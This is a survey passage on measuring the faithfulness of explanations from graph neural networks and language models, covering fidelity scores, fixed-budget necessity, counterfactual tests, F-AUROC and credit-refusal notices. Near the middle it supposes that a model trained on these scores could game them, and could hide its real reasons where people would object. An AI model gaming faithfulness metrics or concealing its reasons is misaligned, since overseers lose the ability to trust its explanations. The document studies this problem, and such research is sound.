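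Several of the researchers who developed robust fidelity proposed F-Fidelity in 2024. It combines partial deletion with fine-tuning to address a weakness of ROAR called information leakage. Suppose an explanation method always marks the left side of an image for one class and the right side for the other. After the marked side is deleted, a retrained model can identify the class from the position of the gap, so accuracy stays high even if the deletion removed all the real evidence. F-Fidelity instead fine-tunes the model on random deletions, so the position of the gaps doesn't reveal the class. It then deletes a random part of each explanation, small enough to resemble the gaps in the fine-tuning data.

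The whole input's score depends on how much F-Fidelity deletes. If it deletes the same share of every explanation, the argument about robust Fidelity+ applies and the whole input keeps its advantage. If a limit on total deletions takes effect, a larger explanation loses a smaller share of its elements. Some deletions can then fall on irrelevant elements instead of relevant ones, which lowers the score.

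### Why irrelevant edges cost nothing

Azzolin and colleagues (2025) examine the complaint about irrelevant elements. Their simplest example is a line of nodes, u₁ ← u₂ ← … ← uₙ, in which each node passes information to the one on its left. A one-layer GNN predicts the class of u₁. Information travels only one step per layer, so the prediction can depend only on u₁ and u₂, and the edge between them is the only relevant one.

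A perfect explanation marks this edge alone, and a bad one marks the entire line. Fidelity+ deletes all the marked edges, which leaves u₁ disconnected in both cases. The model receives the same input for u₁ each time, so the two explanations get the same score, even if the line has a thousand nodes.

Deleting edges at random doesn't help if each edge is deleted independently. The edge between u₁ and u₂ is just as likely to be deleted whether the explanation marks one edge or a thousand. Azzolin and colleagues' Proposition 2, which shows that irrelevant edges leave Fidelity+ unchanged, also covers robust Fidelity+.

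Their remedy is to delete a fixed number of marked edges, b, chosen at random with every combination equally likely. Their Proposition 3 states that the resulting score does depend on the number of irrelevant edges. If an explanation has n edges, of which r are relevant, the probability of deleting at least one relevant edge is:

P = 1 − C(n − r, b) / C(n, b)

C(n, b) is the number of ways to choose b edges from n. For example, there are 45 ways to choose two edges from ten. If two of the ten are relevant, 28 of those choices miss both, so the probability of deleting at least one relevant edge is 17/45, or 0.378. The table shows how this probability changes as irrelevant edges are added to two relevant ones.

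| Edges marked | Delete all of them | Delete each with probability 0.3 | Delete exactly two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.700 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.378 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.195 |

When the number of deletions is fixed, irrelevant edges in an explanation draw deletions away from the relevant ones. If the whole graph has 20 edges, marking all of them gives the lowest probability in the last column. The whole input can therefore score lower than a smaller explanation even when no evidence counts against the prediction, which doesn't happen with Fidelity+ or robust Fidelity+.

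Azzolin and colleagues call the average effect of such deletions a degree of necessity, referred to below as fixed-budget necessity. They tested it on explanations from GSAT, the self-explaining GNN that marked entire texts in the earlier sentiment experiment. They used the Motif2 dataset, in which one of three shapes determines a graph's class. When they enlarged each explanation from the top 30% of edges to the top 90%, Robust Fidelity+, with a deletion probability of 0.3, rose from 18 to 21 on a scale of 0 to 100. Fixed-budget necessity fell from 54 to 34.

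The averages come from five training runs, with standard deviations of 2 to 4 points, so the fall is much larger than the variation between runs. Azzolin and colleagues found the same general pattern with another model, LECI, on Motif2 and on a molecule dataset. These results support the propositions, but the levels of the two scores aren't directly comparable, because for a graph of average size the budget was enough to delete the entire 30% explanation, whereas robust Fidelity+ deleted only about a third of it.

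The full evaluation by Azzolin and colleagues takes the harmonic mean of necessity and sufficiency, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with higher values better. Including sufficiency helps large explanations, since the whole input has a sufficiency of 1. If the whole input's necessity were 0.34, like that of the 90% explanation, its combined score would be 0.51. The 30% explanation, with a necessity of 0.54, would still score higher if its sufficiency were above about 0.48.

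### How to choose the number of deletions

The penalty for adding irrelevant edges almost disappears if the number of deletions grows with the explanation. With two relevant edges, if 20% of the marked edges are deleted, the probability of deleting at least one relevant edge is 0.400 for five marked edges, 0.378 for ten and 0.368 for 20.

Tying the budget to the size of the input graph causes a different problem, because an explanation's score then depends on edges it doesn't mark. Azzolin and colleagues consider an explanation with two edges, only one of them relevant, and a budget of 10% of the graph's edges. If the graph has ten edges, the score deletes one marked edge, which has a one in two chance of being the relevant one. If the graph has 20 edges, the score deletes both marked edges, so the same explanation gets a better score.

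They therefore set b as a share of the average graph size in the dataset, making it the same for every graph. This works best when graphs are similar in size. In the Amazon data that Funke and colleagues used, the part of the graph that can influence a prediction ranged from one node to 6,428, with a median of 708. A budget based on the average would delete the smallest of these graphs entirely and barely change the largest.

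The choice of b also determines which explanations can score highest. The table shows this for the four-feature model, now with weights of 3, 1, 0.1 and 0.1. If an explanation has fewer features than the budget, all of them are deleted.

| Features marked | Fidelity+ | Necessity with b = 1 | Necessity with b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.590 | **0.590** | 0.590 |
| First and second | 0.758 | 0.361 | **0.758** |
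| First three | 0.770 | 0.244 | 0.507 |
| All four | **0.781** | 0.185 | 0.383 |

Fidelity+ is highest for the whole input, whereas fixed-budget necessity is highest for one feature when the budget is one and for two features when the budget is two. For any explanation with at least b elements, fixed-budget necessity is the average effect of deleting b of them, taken over every possible choice. An average can't be higher than the largest value in it, so no such explanation can score higher than the one that marks only the b elements whose joint deletion has the largest effect.

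Fixed-budget necessity thus favours explanations of a particular size, which the researcher sets by choosing b. Azzolin and colleagues set b to 30% of the average graph in the GSAT experiment and to 5% in their other experiments, so these budgets favour explanations of very different sizes. The method changes what is deleted, but it excludes the whole input for much the same reason as a size limit would.

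A small budget can also fail when evidence is redundant. In the earlier example with ten sufficient sets, a budget of fewer than ten deletions is too small to change the class, so even an explanation that marks all ten sets scores 0 in the accuracy form.

Proposition 3 does not cover relevant edges, so the whole input can still score perfectly when every edge matters. Suppose a GNN classifies a molecule as mutagenic only if all 20 of its bonds are present. Deleting any two bonds changes the class, so the whole molecule gets a perfect score with a budget of two. Any pair of bonds gets the same score, although it omits 18 bonds that the prediction needs. Such cases may not be rare, since Azzolin and colleagues prove that, in one theoretically important class of GNNs, everything that can reach the prediction affects it.

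## The case for correlating mentions with effects in language models' explanations

A language model's written explanation of its answer may draw on background knowledge that isn't in the input, so researchers can't always grade it by deleting what it marks. They can instead change the input and check whether the explanation mentions the change. The whole-input problem reappears here, because an explanation that repeats the entire input mentions every change. The proposed remedy compares how often explanations mention changes that affected the prediction with how often they mention changes that did not, without limiting the explanation's size or altering the deletion.

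### The Counterfactual Test

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Counterfactual Test (CT). A researcher inserts a word or short phrase into the input and runs the model again. If the prediction changes, the insertion apparently mattered, so the new explanation should mention it. If the explanation contains none of the inserted words, it counts as unfaithful.

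One of their examples comes from e-SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The first sentence describes a musician in a black suit, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral", meaning neither. When the researchers changed "suit" to "blue suit", it switched to "contradiction", which is reasonable because the suit is black. But its explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which doesn't mention the word "blue".

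Atanasova and colleagues tested four versions of a small language model, T5-base, on three datasets. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the inputs, as well as phrases from a second model trained to change the prediction. Together, the two methods exposed unfaithful explanations for up to 37% of test inputs on e-SNLI and up to 59% on CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions. The researchers warn that a model could pass the test perfectly and still give unfaithful explanations.

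*The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can pass the CT trivially. If it repeats its input word for word as the explanation, it always mentions the inserted word, so its unfaithfulness is 0% even though the explanation doesn't show which words mattered.

### From mentions to correlations

Siegel and colleagues (2024) argue that a useful explanation must also leave out what had little effect. Their Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) therefore uses all the insertions, including those that leave the predicted class unchanged. It measures the effect of each one by the total variation distance (TVD) between the model's class probabilities before the insertion, P, and after it, Q:

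TVD = ½ Σ |P(class) − Q(class)|

TVD is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if they shift completely from some classes to others. With two classes, moving one class's probability from 49% to 51% gives a TVD of 0.02, and moving it from 1% to 49% gives 0.48. The CT counts only the first change, because the second doesn't affect which class is most likely.

The CCT is the correlation between TVD and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. If p is the share of insertions that the explanations mention, it equals:

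CCT = √(p(1 − p)) × (average TVD when mentioned − average TVD when not mentioned) / (standard deviation of TVD)

A positive score means that explanations tend to mention the more influential words, and a score of 0 means that mentions are uncorrelated with influence.

The two tests can disagree sharply. These are the results for Llama 2 70B when it answered first and explained afterwards. ECQA consists of common-sense questions with five possible answers, and in ComVE the task is to pick which of two sentences defies common sense.

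| Dataset | CT unfaithfulness (lower is better) | CCT (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA has the best result on the CT and the worst on the CCT. Its explanations tend to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words affected the answer. This is a milder form of repeating the whole input, though no one was trying to game the test.

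### A two-by-two table

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, simplified the CCT by replacing TVD with a yes-or-no measure of whether the predicted class changed. The result, the phi-CCT, can be calculated from four counts. Suppose a researcher makes 1,000 insertions, of which 100 change the prediction:

| | Prediction changed | Prediction unchanged |
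|---|---|---|
| Explanation mentions the word | a = 60 | b = 90 |
| Explanation omits the word | c = 40 | d = 810 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of influential words that the explanations mention, here 60/100 = 0.6. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of uninfluential words that they mention, here 90/900 = 0.1. The phi-CCT is the correlation between the two yes-or-no variables:

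phi-CCT = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) = 45,000 / 107,121 = 0.42

If the explanations repeat the whole input instead, a is 100, b is 900, and c and d are both 0, so the TPR and FPR are both 1. The CT gives a perfect score because it depends only on the TPR. The phi-CCT is 0/0, which is undefined, because every word is mentioned and a constant can't correlate with anything. Explanations that mention a random 99% of words have a TPR and FPR of about 0.99 and a phi-CCT of about 0.

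Siegel and colleagues (2025) generalise this by calling a metric gameable to a given score if a model can reach that score with mentions that are statistically independent of the effects. They prove that the CT is gameable to a perfect 1, whereas independent mentions give an expected CCT and phi-CCT of 0 in large samples. The second proof doesn't cover exact repetition, where the correlation is undefined, so an evaluator has to decide in advance to treat that case as a failure.

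They identify the same weakness in tests from Madsen, Chandar and Reddy's *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, which check a model's claims about which words are important. Some of these tests don't limit how many words the model may name, so a model can do well by naming every word, just as an explanation that includes the whole input does well on Fidelity+.

### Verbosity and rare effects

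The correlation penalises unnecessary mentions, but the size of the penalty depends on how often insertions change the prediction. If k is the number of insertions that change it divided by the number that don't, then:

phi-CCT = √k (TPR − FPR) / √((k × TPR + FPR)(k(1 − TPR) + 1 − FPR))

The next table applies this formula to two invented sets of explanations. The concise set mentions few words, while the comprehensive set mentions most of the influential words and many others.

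| Explanations | TPR | FPR | phi-CCT if 50% of insertions change the prediction | If 10% do | If 1.4% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.38 | **0.39** | **0.22** |
| Comprehensive | 0.80 | 0.30 | **0.50** | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The comprehensive explanations score higher than the concise ones only when insertions often change the prediction. In practice they rarely do. On ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the class predicted by Qwen 2.5 72B, and the model scored as more faithful on both correlations when its instructions asked for concise explanations. The correlation therefore favors a certain length of explanation, as fixed-budget necessity does, but which length it favors depends on how influential the inserted words are. Someone checking a model for hidden bias might reasonably prefer explanations that omit less.

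To remove this dependence, Siegel and colleagues (2025) propose F-AUROC. They test a model under five length settings, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", including one with no length instruction, and plot the TPR against the FPR for each. They add the points (0, 0), for mentioning nothing, and (1, 1), for mentioning everything, then measure the area under the outer boundary of all the points. Neither rate depends on how common changes are. If the two invented sets above came from one model, its F-AUROC would be 0.79.

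Every model's F-AUROC curve automatically includes the point (1, 1), so repeating the input doesn't raise the score, and a model whose mentions are unrelated to effects should score about 0.5. Systematically mentioning the wrong words would make the phi-CCT negative, but F-AUROC can't fall below 0.5. F-AUROC also covers a model's whole range of explanations, while a user normally sees only one and still doesn't know how detailed it should be.

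### Results from 75 models

The 2025 study covers 75 language models from 13 families, 41 of them trained to follow instructions. Siegel and colleagues made 20,000 insertions on each of three datasets (e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE), adding random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. They then used a language model to keep the 5% of altered sentences that sounded most natural. They tested each instruction-following model with 20 combinations of prompts, varying the requested length, whether the explanation came before or after the answer, and whether the prompt included human-written explanations.

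Across all combinations of model, dataset and prompt, the phi-CCT accounted for 92% of the variance in the CCT, while the original CT accounted for only 9%. Ignoring the exact probabilities therefore makes little difference when comparing averages. This is useful because companies don't always disclose their models' probabilities, and the phi-CCT needs only the text that a model produces.

Larger models had a higher F-AUROC than smaller ones in the same family, and every measure rose with accuracy on the underlying tasks. Instruction training did not help as consistently. By the phi-CCT, instruction-trained models had the most faithful explanations on ECQA, but models without instruction training had the most faithful ones on e-SNLI. Explanation length probably accounts for much of this. Models without instruction training imitated the length of the human explanations in their prompts. Those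 human explanations were longer than the instruction-trained models' own explanations on ECQA and shorter on the other two datasets.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) extends both tests to images by using an editing model to remove one object, such as a backpack. It covers eight models and 5,307 pairs of images. Its version of the CT counts an explanation as a failure only if the predicted answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the object, so every explanation passes when the answer stays the same. The table averages results over the eight models and compares explanations written after the answer with step-by-step reasoning written before it.

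| Dataset | Measure | Explanation after the answer | Reasoning before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | CT | 0.951 | 0.930 |
| A-OKVQA | CCT | 0.303 | 0.200 |
| SNLI-VE | CT | 0.949 | 0.895 |
| SNLI-VE | CCT | 0.264 | 0.129 |

The CT scores are all high mostly because removing an object rarely changes the answer. In a sample of 500 SNLI-VE images, removing an object changed Qwen3.5-9B's answer 9.4% of the time when the model answered first. Explanations that never mentioned any object would therefore have scored about 0.91 on that sample. The model scored 0.96 on the full dataset. If its answers changed as often there, its explanations failed to mention the object in roughly two-fifths of the cases where removing it changed the answer.

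### Mentioning a word without giving it as a reason

All these tests record whether a word appears, regardless of what the explanation says about it. An explanation that calls the inserted word irrelevant to the answer still counts as mentioning it, and so does an incoherent explanation that contains the word. The text versions look for the word or another form of it, so they miss synonyms. The image study used a language model to recognise mentions, and the model's judgements were correct in 92% of the 141 examples that people checked. This helps with synonyms but doesn't show whether the explanation presents the object as a reason.

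The insertions are also a narrow sample of what might influence a model. The text studies by Siegel and colleagues insert only single adjectives and adverbs, so they don't show whether explanations are faithful about nouns, numbers or sentence order. Redundant evidence is also a problem, because inserting a second sufficient reason for the same answer hardly changes the prediction. An explanation that cites the new reason then counts as a false positive, even if the model relies on it.

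A change in the prediction doesn't prove that the model relied on the inserted word either. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that the insertion might instead have drawn the model's attention to another part of the input. They suspect that this is rare but leave the question to later research.

The proof about gaming has another gap, because it rules out only explanations whose mentions are independent of the effects. Someone who had never used the model could guess that "blue" matters when the other sentence describes a black suit. If the model usually responds to such words as people would, explanations based on these guesses would score a positive correlation. They would still be trivial in the sense used so far, because producing them requires no knowledge of the model.

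Common sense sometimes fails to predict which words will affect a model's answer. When Qwen 2.5 72B had to decide whether a man sweeping the ground was outdoors, describing a nearby building as "greyish" moved it from 99.8% confidence in "neutral" to 93.8% confidence in "entailment". The model's explanation didn't mention the word. But Siegel and colleagues (2025) accept that on ordinary tasks the most convincing explanation may also be the faithful one. Larger models could therefore score higher partly because they solve these tasks as people do, without being any better at reporting how they reached an answer.

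They also describe how a model trained on these scores could raise them without becoming reliably faithful. It could discuss only adjectives and adverbs, or list influential words without explaining their role. More worryingly, if its training also rewarded human approval, it could learn to explain itself faithfully except when people would object to its real reasons.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much a model's explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs, rather than counting mentions. An explanation that only repeats the input should not help an observer who can already see it, and one that names the right word but misdescribes its role could lead to wrong predictions.

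### Counterfactuals with needlessly large edits

Researchers can also get a checkable explanation by asking the model what would have changed its answer. If a model predicts that a patient has heart disease, its explanation might be that it would have predicted otherwise if the patient's blood pressure had been 110. Researchers can test this claim by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) calls such an explanation valid if the prediction changes, and minimal if no smaller edit would have changed it.

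A model can achieve validity by changing almost everything, much as a whole-input explanation can score well on Fidelity+ by deleting everything. To measure how far models overshoot, Mayne and colleagues built three simple datasets about income, house prices and heart disease. Each has two to four features and contains every combination of their permitted values, between 1,600 and 1,936 cases in all. The researchers collected each model's prediction for every case, so they knew exactly which edit was the smallest that would work. For an original case z and the model's proposed edit z′, they calculated:

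Excess distance = d(z, z′) − d(z, nearest case with the other prediction)

Here d is Gower's distance, which divides the change in each numerical feature by that feature's range and averages the results. Suppose a model predicts that a house with 3,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors is worth less than $1.5 million, and the smallest edit that would change this prediction is increasing the area to 5,000 square feet. That edit has a distance of 0.05. Changing every feature to its maximum (10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors) has a distance of 0.64, so its excess distance is 0.59.

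The seven models tested usually gave valid explanations, but the edits were much larger than necessary. The explanations from OpenAI's o3 were always valid on all three datasets, with average excess distances of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it proposed the largest possible house 46% of the time. Across all models and datasets, only 2.9% of explanations matched a smallest successful edit.

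When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would change the prediction, the models overcorrected, often making edits too small to change it. On the income data, average validity fell from 97% to 36%. The valid edits were much closer to minimal, with average excess distances of 0.01 to 0.02 for o3, but these averages leave out the failures. Small edits tend to succeed only when the original case is close to the point where the prediction changes. Exact matches rose to 14.9%, and no model exceeded 32% on any dataset.

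Requiring minimal edits revealed a weakness that perfect validity scores had obscured. A patient who acted on one of the invalid explanations could lower their blood pressure by the suggested amount without changing the model's prediction.

The result doesn't seem to depend on the details of the experiment. Mayne and colleagues found the same trade-off for Llama 3.3 70B with three other measures of distance and with 20 rewordings of each request. Unstable predictions don't explain it. When they reworded the income question in 50 ways, 91% of Llama's failed edits failed with every wording. Arithmetic isn't the main obstacle, at least for the strongest models, since o3 correctly identified the nearest of four cases in all 1,000 trials.

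The models may be poor at predicting their own behaviour. In 30 samples of its reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly tried to predict its own answer, and it often wrote as if the predictions came from another model. Instructing it to predict its own answer for each candidate edit raised validity on house prices only from 21% to 23%. Much more capable models have appeared since, but among these seven there was no clear link between general ability and success at this task. Mayne and colleagues suggest that new training objectives may be necessary, because standard training never rewards a model for correctly predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

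## Whether the whole input is sometimes the right answer

A model can rely on its entire input, and an accurate explanation would then have to mark all of it. The remedies described so far would still treat that explanation as a failure. Researchers disagree about whether its length makes it less faithful. If faithfulness only means accuracy, the explanation is faithful and its length is a separate fault, but if an explanation has to pick out what mattered most, brevity is part of being accurate.

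### A GNN that uses everything

Azzolin and colleagues (2025) prove that for some GNNs, the whole input is the only strictly faithful explanation. They call an explanation strictly faithful if it is both strictly sufficient, meaning that no change to the graph outside the explanation affects the model's output, and strictly necessary, meaning that every change inside it does.

This definition doesn't limit an explanation's size, but it excludes irrelevant elements. In the four-feature model with weights of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the only strictly faithful explanation marks the first two features. Marking all four is strictly sufficient but not strictly necessary, because deleting the third feature changes nothing.

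Their Proposition 4 covers injective GNNs, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Theorists value injectivity because a GNN needs it to match the Weisfeiler-Lehman test, a standard procedure for telling graphs apart. When an injective GNN with L layers classifies a graph, the only strictly faithful explanation is the whole graph. When it classifies a node, the only strictly faithful explanation is the node's L-hop neighbourhood, which is everything within L edges of it.

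Suppose an explanation omits an edge whose information can reach the prediction. Deleting that edge leaves the explanation intact but changes the output, by injectivity, so the explanation isn't strictly sufficient. An explanation that includes everything that can reach the prediction is strictly sufficient, because nothing outside it can affect the output. It is also strictly necessary, because injectivity means that deleting any part of it changes the output.

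The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Two classes.** Any change in one class's probability then changes the other's too. With three classes, a deletion could shift probability between the two rivals and leave the predicted class's probability unchanged.
- **No additions.** Researchers may delete parts of the graph but not add any. If they could add the pattern that defines the opposite class, there might be no strictly faithful explanation at all.
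- **Local connections.** For node classification, each layer passes information only between neighbours.
- **Probabilities.** The result doesn't apply to the accuracy form, because a change in confidence often leaves the top class the same.

Under these assumptions, anyone who knows the graph and the number of layers can write down the strictly faithful explanation without looking at the trained weights. Two networks trained to give opposite answers would have the same strictly faithful explanation. The explanation is therefore trivial, even though it is completely accurate. It can also be very large, typically hundreds of nodes in the Amazon data mentioned earlier.

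Real networks may not meet the central assumption that the classifier is injective. Azzolin and colleagues note that other research has questioned whether training can produce such a classifier. They also describe how self-explaining GNNs could avoid the result. A small explanation can be strictly faithful if the selecting part always picks the same subgraph, however the rest of the graph changes, and an injective classifier sees only that subgraph. They present this as a conceptual blueprint, since popular designs let information from the rest of the graph leak into the prediction.

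### How small an effect counts

Azzolin and colleagues respond to Proposition 4 by giving up strict faithfulness and looking for explanations that are faithful enough and smaller than the whole graph. This is reasonable because the strict definition treats all effects alike, however small. In a four-feature model with weights of 3, 1, 0.001 and 0.001, deleting the last feature changes the probability by about 0.0001, yet a strictly faithful explanation must include it.

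The next table uses weights of 3, 1, 0.1 and 0.1, again with a bias of −2. The two requirements are still sufficiency and necessity, but the table varies how much the output must move to count as changed.

| What counts as a change | The only explanation that meets both requirements |
|---|---|
| Any change in the probability | All four features |
| A change of more than 0.05 in the probability | First and second |
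| A different predicted class | First |

Each of the three explanations is accurate by its own standard, and the whole input is right only by the strictest. Azzolin and colleagues recommend choosing the standard to suit the use, with strict standards where the stakes are high or someone might manipulate the input, and looser ones where only minor changes are likely.

### Datasets without a small explanation

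Azzolin and colleagues also found explanations that spread over entire graphs in practice. They trained GSAT and LECI, models that select a subgraph before predicting, on a dataset of molecules (LBAPcore) and a dataset of sentences labelled by sentiment (SST2). In the training runs they plotted, both models gave nearly every edge the same relevance score.

Selecting a subgraph brought little benefit on these datasets. On test data that differed from the training data, an ordinary GIN scored 70 on LBAPcore, compared with 71 for LECI and 70 for GSAT. On SST2, GIN scored 80, LECI 83 and GSAT 79. When Azzolin and colleagues forced LECI to mark each edge as fully in or fully out, its faithfulness score fell from 43 to 24 on LBAPcore and from 26 to 18 on SST2, while its accuracy barely changed.

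They suggest that these tasks depend on information from the whole graph. On SST2, a language model computes each word's features from the entire sentence, so those features already contain information about the other words. Marking a single word would not isolate its contribution.

The evidence is suggestive, but a selector that had learned nothing could also give every edge the same score. Azzolin and colleagues describe both models as having failed to find a small subgraph. The similar accuracies show that good predictions didn't require selection, but they don't show that the models used every edge.

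### Minimal sufficient subgraphs

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* considers only the predicted class. It analyses minimal sufficient subgraphs, which logicians call prime implicants. A subgraph is sufficient in this sense if the model predicts the original class for it and for every larger part of the graph that contains it. It is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. In the earlier molecule, where either of two NO2 groups is enough to keep the prediction, each group is a minimal sufficient subgraph.

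The paper proves that an explanation has the highest possible sufficiency exactly when it contains a minimal sufficient subgraph, because only then does the class stay the same under every deletion outside the explanation. The whole graph always contains such a subgraph, so it has the highest sufficiency. So does a minimal sufficient subgraph with any amount of the remaining graph added to it.

A minimal sufficient subgraph can differ from the smallest subgraph that gets the same class when given to the model alone. The paper shows that, under idealised assumptions, training several self-explaining GNNs favours the second kind. An early version called these smallest subgraphs "Trivial Explanations", and the version published in 2025 calls them "Minimal Explanations". They aren't trivial in the sense used so far, because finding one requires knowledge of the model.

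A triangle, a graph with three nodes and three edges, illustrates the difference. Suppose one classifier accepts any graph that has an edge, and another accepts any graph in which every node has an edge. Both accept the triangle, and both accept a single edge with its two end nodes, so the smallest explanation is the same for both, although they follow different rules.

The single edge isn't sufficient for the second classifier, which would reject the graph if the third node were present without its edges. That classifier's minimal sufficient subgraphs contain two edges, which together connect all three nodes. In a graph with 100 nodes, they would contain at least 50 edges, so a short explanation would leave out part of what the classifier checks.

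The conflict disappears for classifiers that detect a particular pattern, such as a ring of five nodes. The paper proves that, for these classifiers, the smallest explanation is also a minimal sufficient subgraph, because adding more of the graph can't remove the pattern.

### When one edge is enough but scores zero

A short explanation that is correct and sufficient can still get the worst possible faithfulness score. The paper proves this in Theorem 5.2, using the classifier that accepts any graph with an edge.

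Suppose the graph has five edges, any one of which is enough for the prediction. An explanation that marks one edge then has perfect sufficiency. But its necessity is 0, because deleting that edge doesn't change the class, so its faithfulness, again the harmonic mean of the two, is also 0. Marking four edges doesn't help, because the fifth is still enough for the prediction. Only an explanation that marks all five has a necessity above 0.

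More generally, an explanation has nonzero necessity only if it overlaps with every minimal sufficient subgraph. If it misses one, that subgraph stays intact whichever of the explanation's edges are deleted, and the class is preserved. The same redundancy problem makes the whole graph the best explanation here by the paper's measure. This result depends on which deletions the measure allows. Fixed-budget necessity with a budget of two would give every explanation 0, including the whole graph, because at least three edges would always remain.

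Someone who wants to know why the classifier accepted the graph would learn more from one edge than from all five. But the most informative answer is the rule that any edge is enough, and no selection of edges can express that rule.

The paper therefore proposes models that can also explain themselves with rules. These models combine a self-explaining GNN with a simple linear model that adds up the features of all the nodes, and they learn which part to use. In one test dataset, RedBlueNodes, the task is to predict whether a graph has at least as many red nodes as blue ones.

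If a graph has 30 red nodes and 20 blue ones, any 20 of the red nodes form a minimal sufficient subgraph. There are about 30 million such sets, and none of them shows that the model is counting. The combined model based on GSAT relied on its linear part for this task and was 100% accurate. Without the linear part, its accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance. The linear part's weights also showed the counting rule directly. This explanation was short because it was a rule instead of a subgraph, even though the prediction still depended on the whole graph. However, the model has to be built with a linear part from the start, and a sparse linear rule can express only simple relationships.

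### What an explanation claims

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness is incompletely specified. It requires an accurate claim about the model, but a set of marked words isn't itself a claim. It could mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to support it. The intended use of the explanation has to determine which meaning applies.

They express the missing choices in a single formula. If e is an explanation of input x, and s is the model's score for the output being explained, then:

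Faith(e) = A[ℓ(ω)], with each comparison ω drawn from a distribution ν

Here ν determines which altered inputs to compare with x, ℓ assigns a value to the change in the model's score for each one, and A combines these values. For Fidelity+, the only altered input is x without the marked elements, and ℓ is the drop in the score. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight existing measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

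All eight measures judge a claim against the model's behaviour, but they test different claims, so more precise measurement wouldn't make them agree. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither different concepts of faithfulness nor imperfect measurement of the same quantity explains most of the disagreement about these measures.

This suggests that whether the whole input is a faithful explanation depends on what the explanation is taken to claim. If the claim is that these elements are enough for the prediction, it is always true. If the claim is that each element affects the prediction, it is true for an injective GNN but false for a model that ignores part of its input. If the claim is that these are the main reasons for the prediction, it is usually false, because a few elements often matter much more than the rest.

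### Reasons for refusing credit

Shanklin and colleagues apply their argument to the notices that American creditors must send to rejected applicants. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of the rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, the stated reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor that uses a scoring system must give every principal reason, even one whose relevance the applicant can't see, such as "age of automobile".

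In its interpretation, the CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. This supports the view that brevity is a virtue separate from accuracy, since the CFPB justifies the advice by helpfulness. But calling the reasons "principal" also makes a claim about which factors mattered most. A notice that listed all 30 factors in a scoring system would omit no principal reason, but it would present minor factors as principal ones.

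These rules remain in force. Shanklin and colleagues report that in 2025 the CFPB withdrew its separate guidance on complex algorithms, and that a 2026 change to the regulation left the notice requirements in place.

Their main example is a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed in 2022. It compares the rejected applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in their scores among factors such as credit history. To find each factor's contribution, it switches the factors one at a time from the reference's values to the applicant's, repeats this in every possible order, and averages each factor's effect across the orders. The notice then names the factors with the largest contributions.

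Fidelity+ would favour listing the whole application here too, because replacing every factor turns the applicant into the approved profile. Shanklin and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only notices that name the same number of factors, but that doesn't determine how many factors a notice should name.

They find good support for setting the reference close to the standard for approval, because a notice explains why the creditor refused an application instead of approving it. The bank's researchers allow for such a reference, but their illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each factor. Comparing an applicant with such a strong profile could highlight shortcomings that weren't needed to explain the refusal.

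How to treat factors that work together is harder to settle. In one of Shanklin and colleagues' examples, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The bank's procedure splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each of the first two factors. The table compares these contributions with Fidelity+, measured as the change in log-odds when the named factors are replaced.

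| Factors named | Sum of contributions | Fidelity+ in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Credit use, missed payments | 5 | 7 |
| Credit use, missed payments, inquiries | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| All four | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The bank's procedure for a two-reason notice selects missed payments and inquiries, but correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of those. If the credit-use figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. A two-reason notice chosen by Fidelity+ would include credit use, but a three-reason notice gets the same score as one with all four, even though credit history is just as responsible as credit use.

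Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone doesn't work in general. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger the same penalty, changing only one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice counts against the bank's ranking, but they don't offer a rule to replace it.

### How to read a perfect score

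The two views are largely compatible. Proposition 4 shows that the whole input can be a true answer when an explanation is meant to mark everything that has any effect. Shanklin and colleagues' argument helps explain why readers seldom want that answer. When an explanation is meant to give the main reasons, as a credit notice is, it must leave out minor ones to be accurate. Otherwise, brevity is a separate requirement, and we can't expect a faithfulness score to ensure it.

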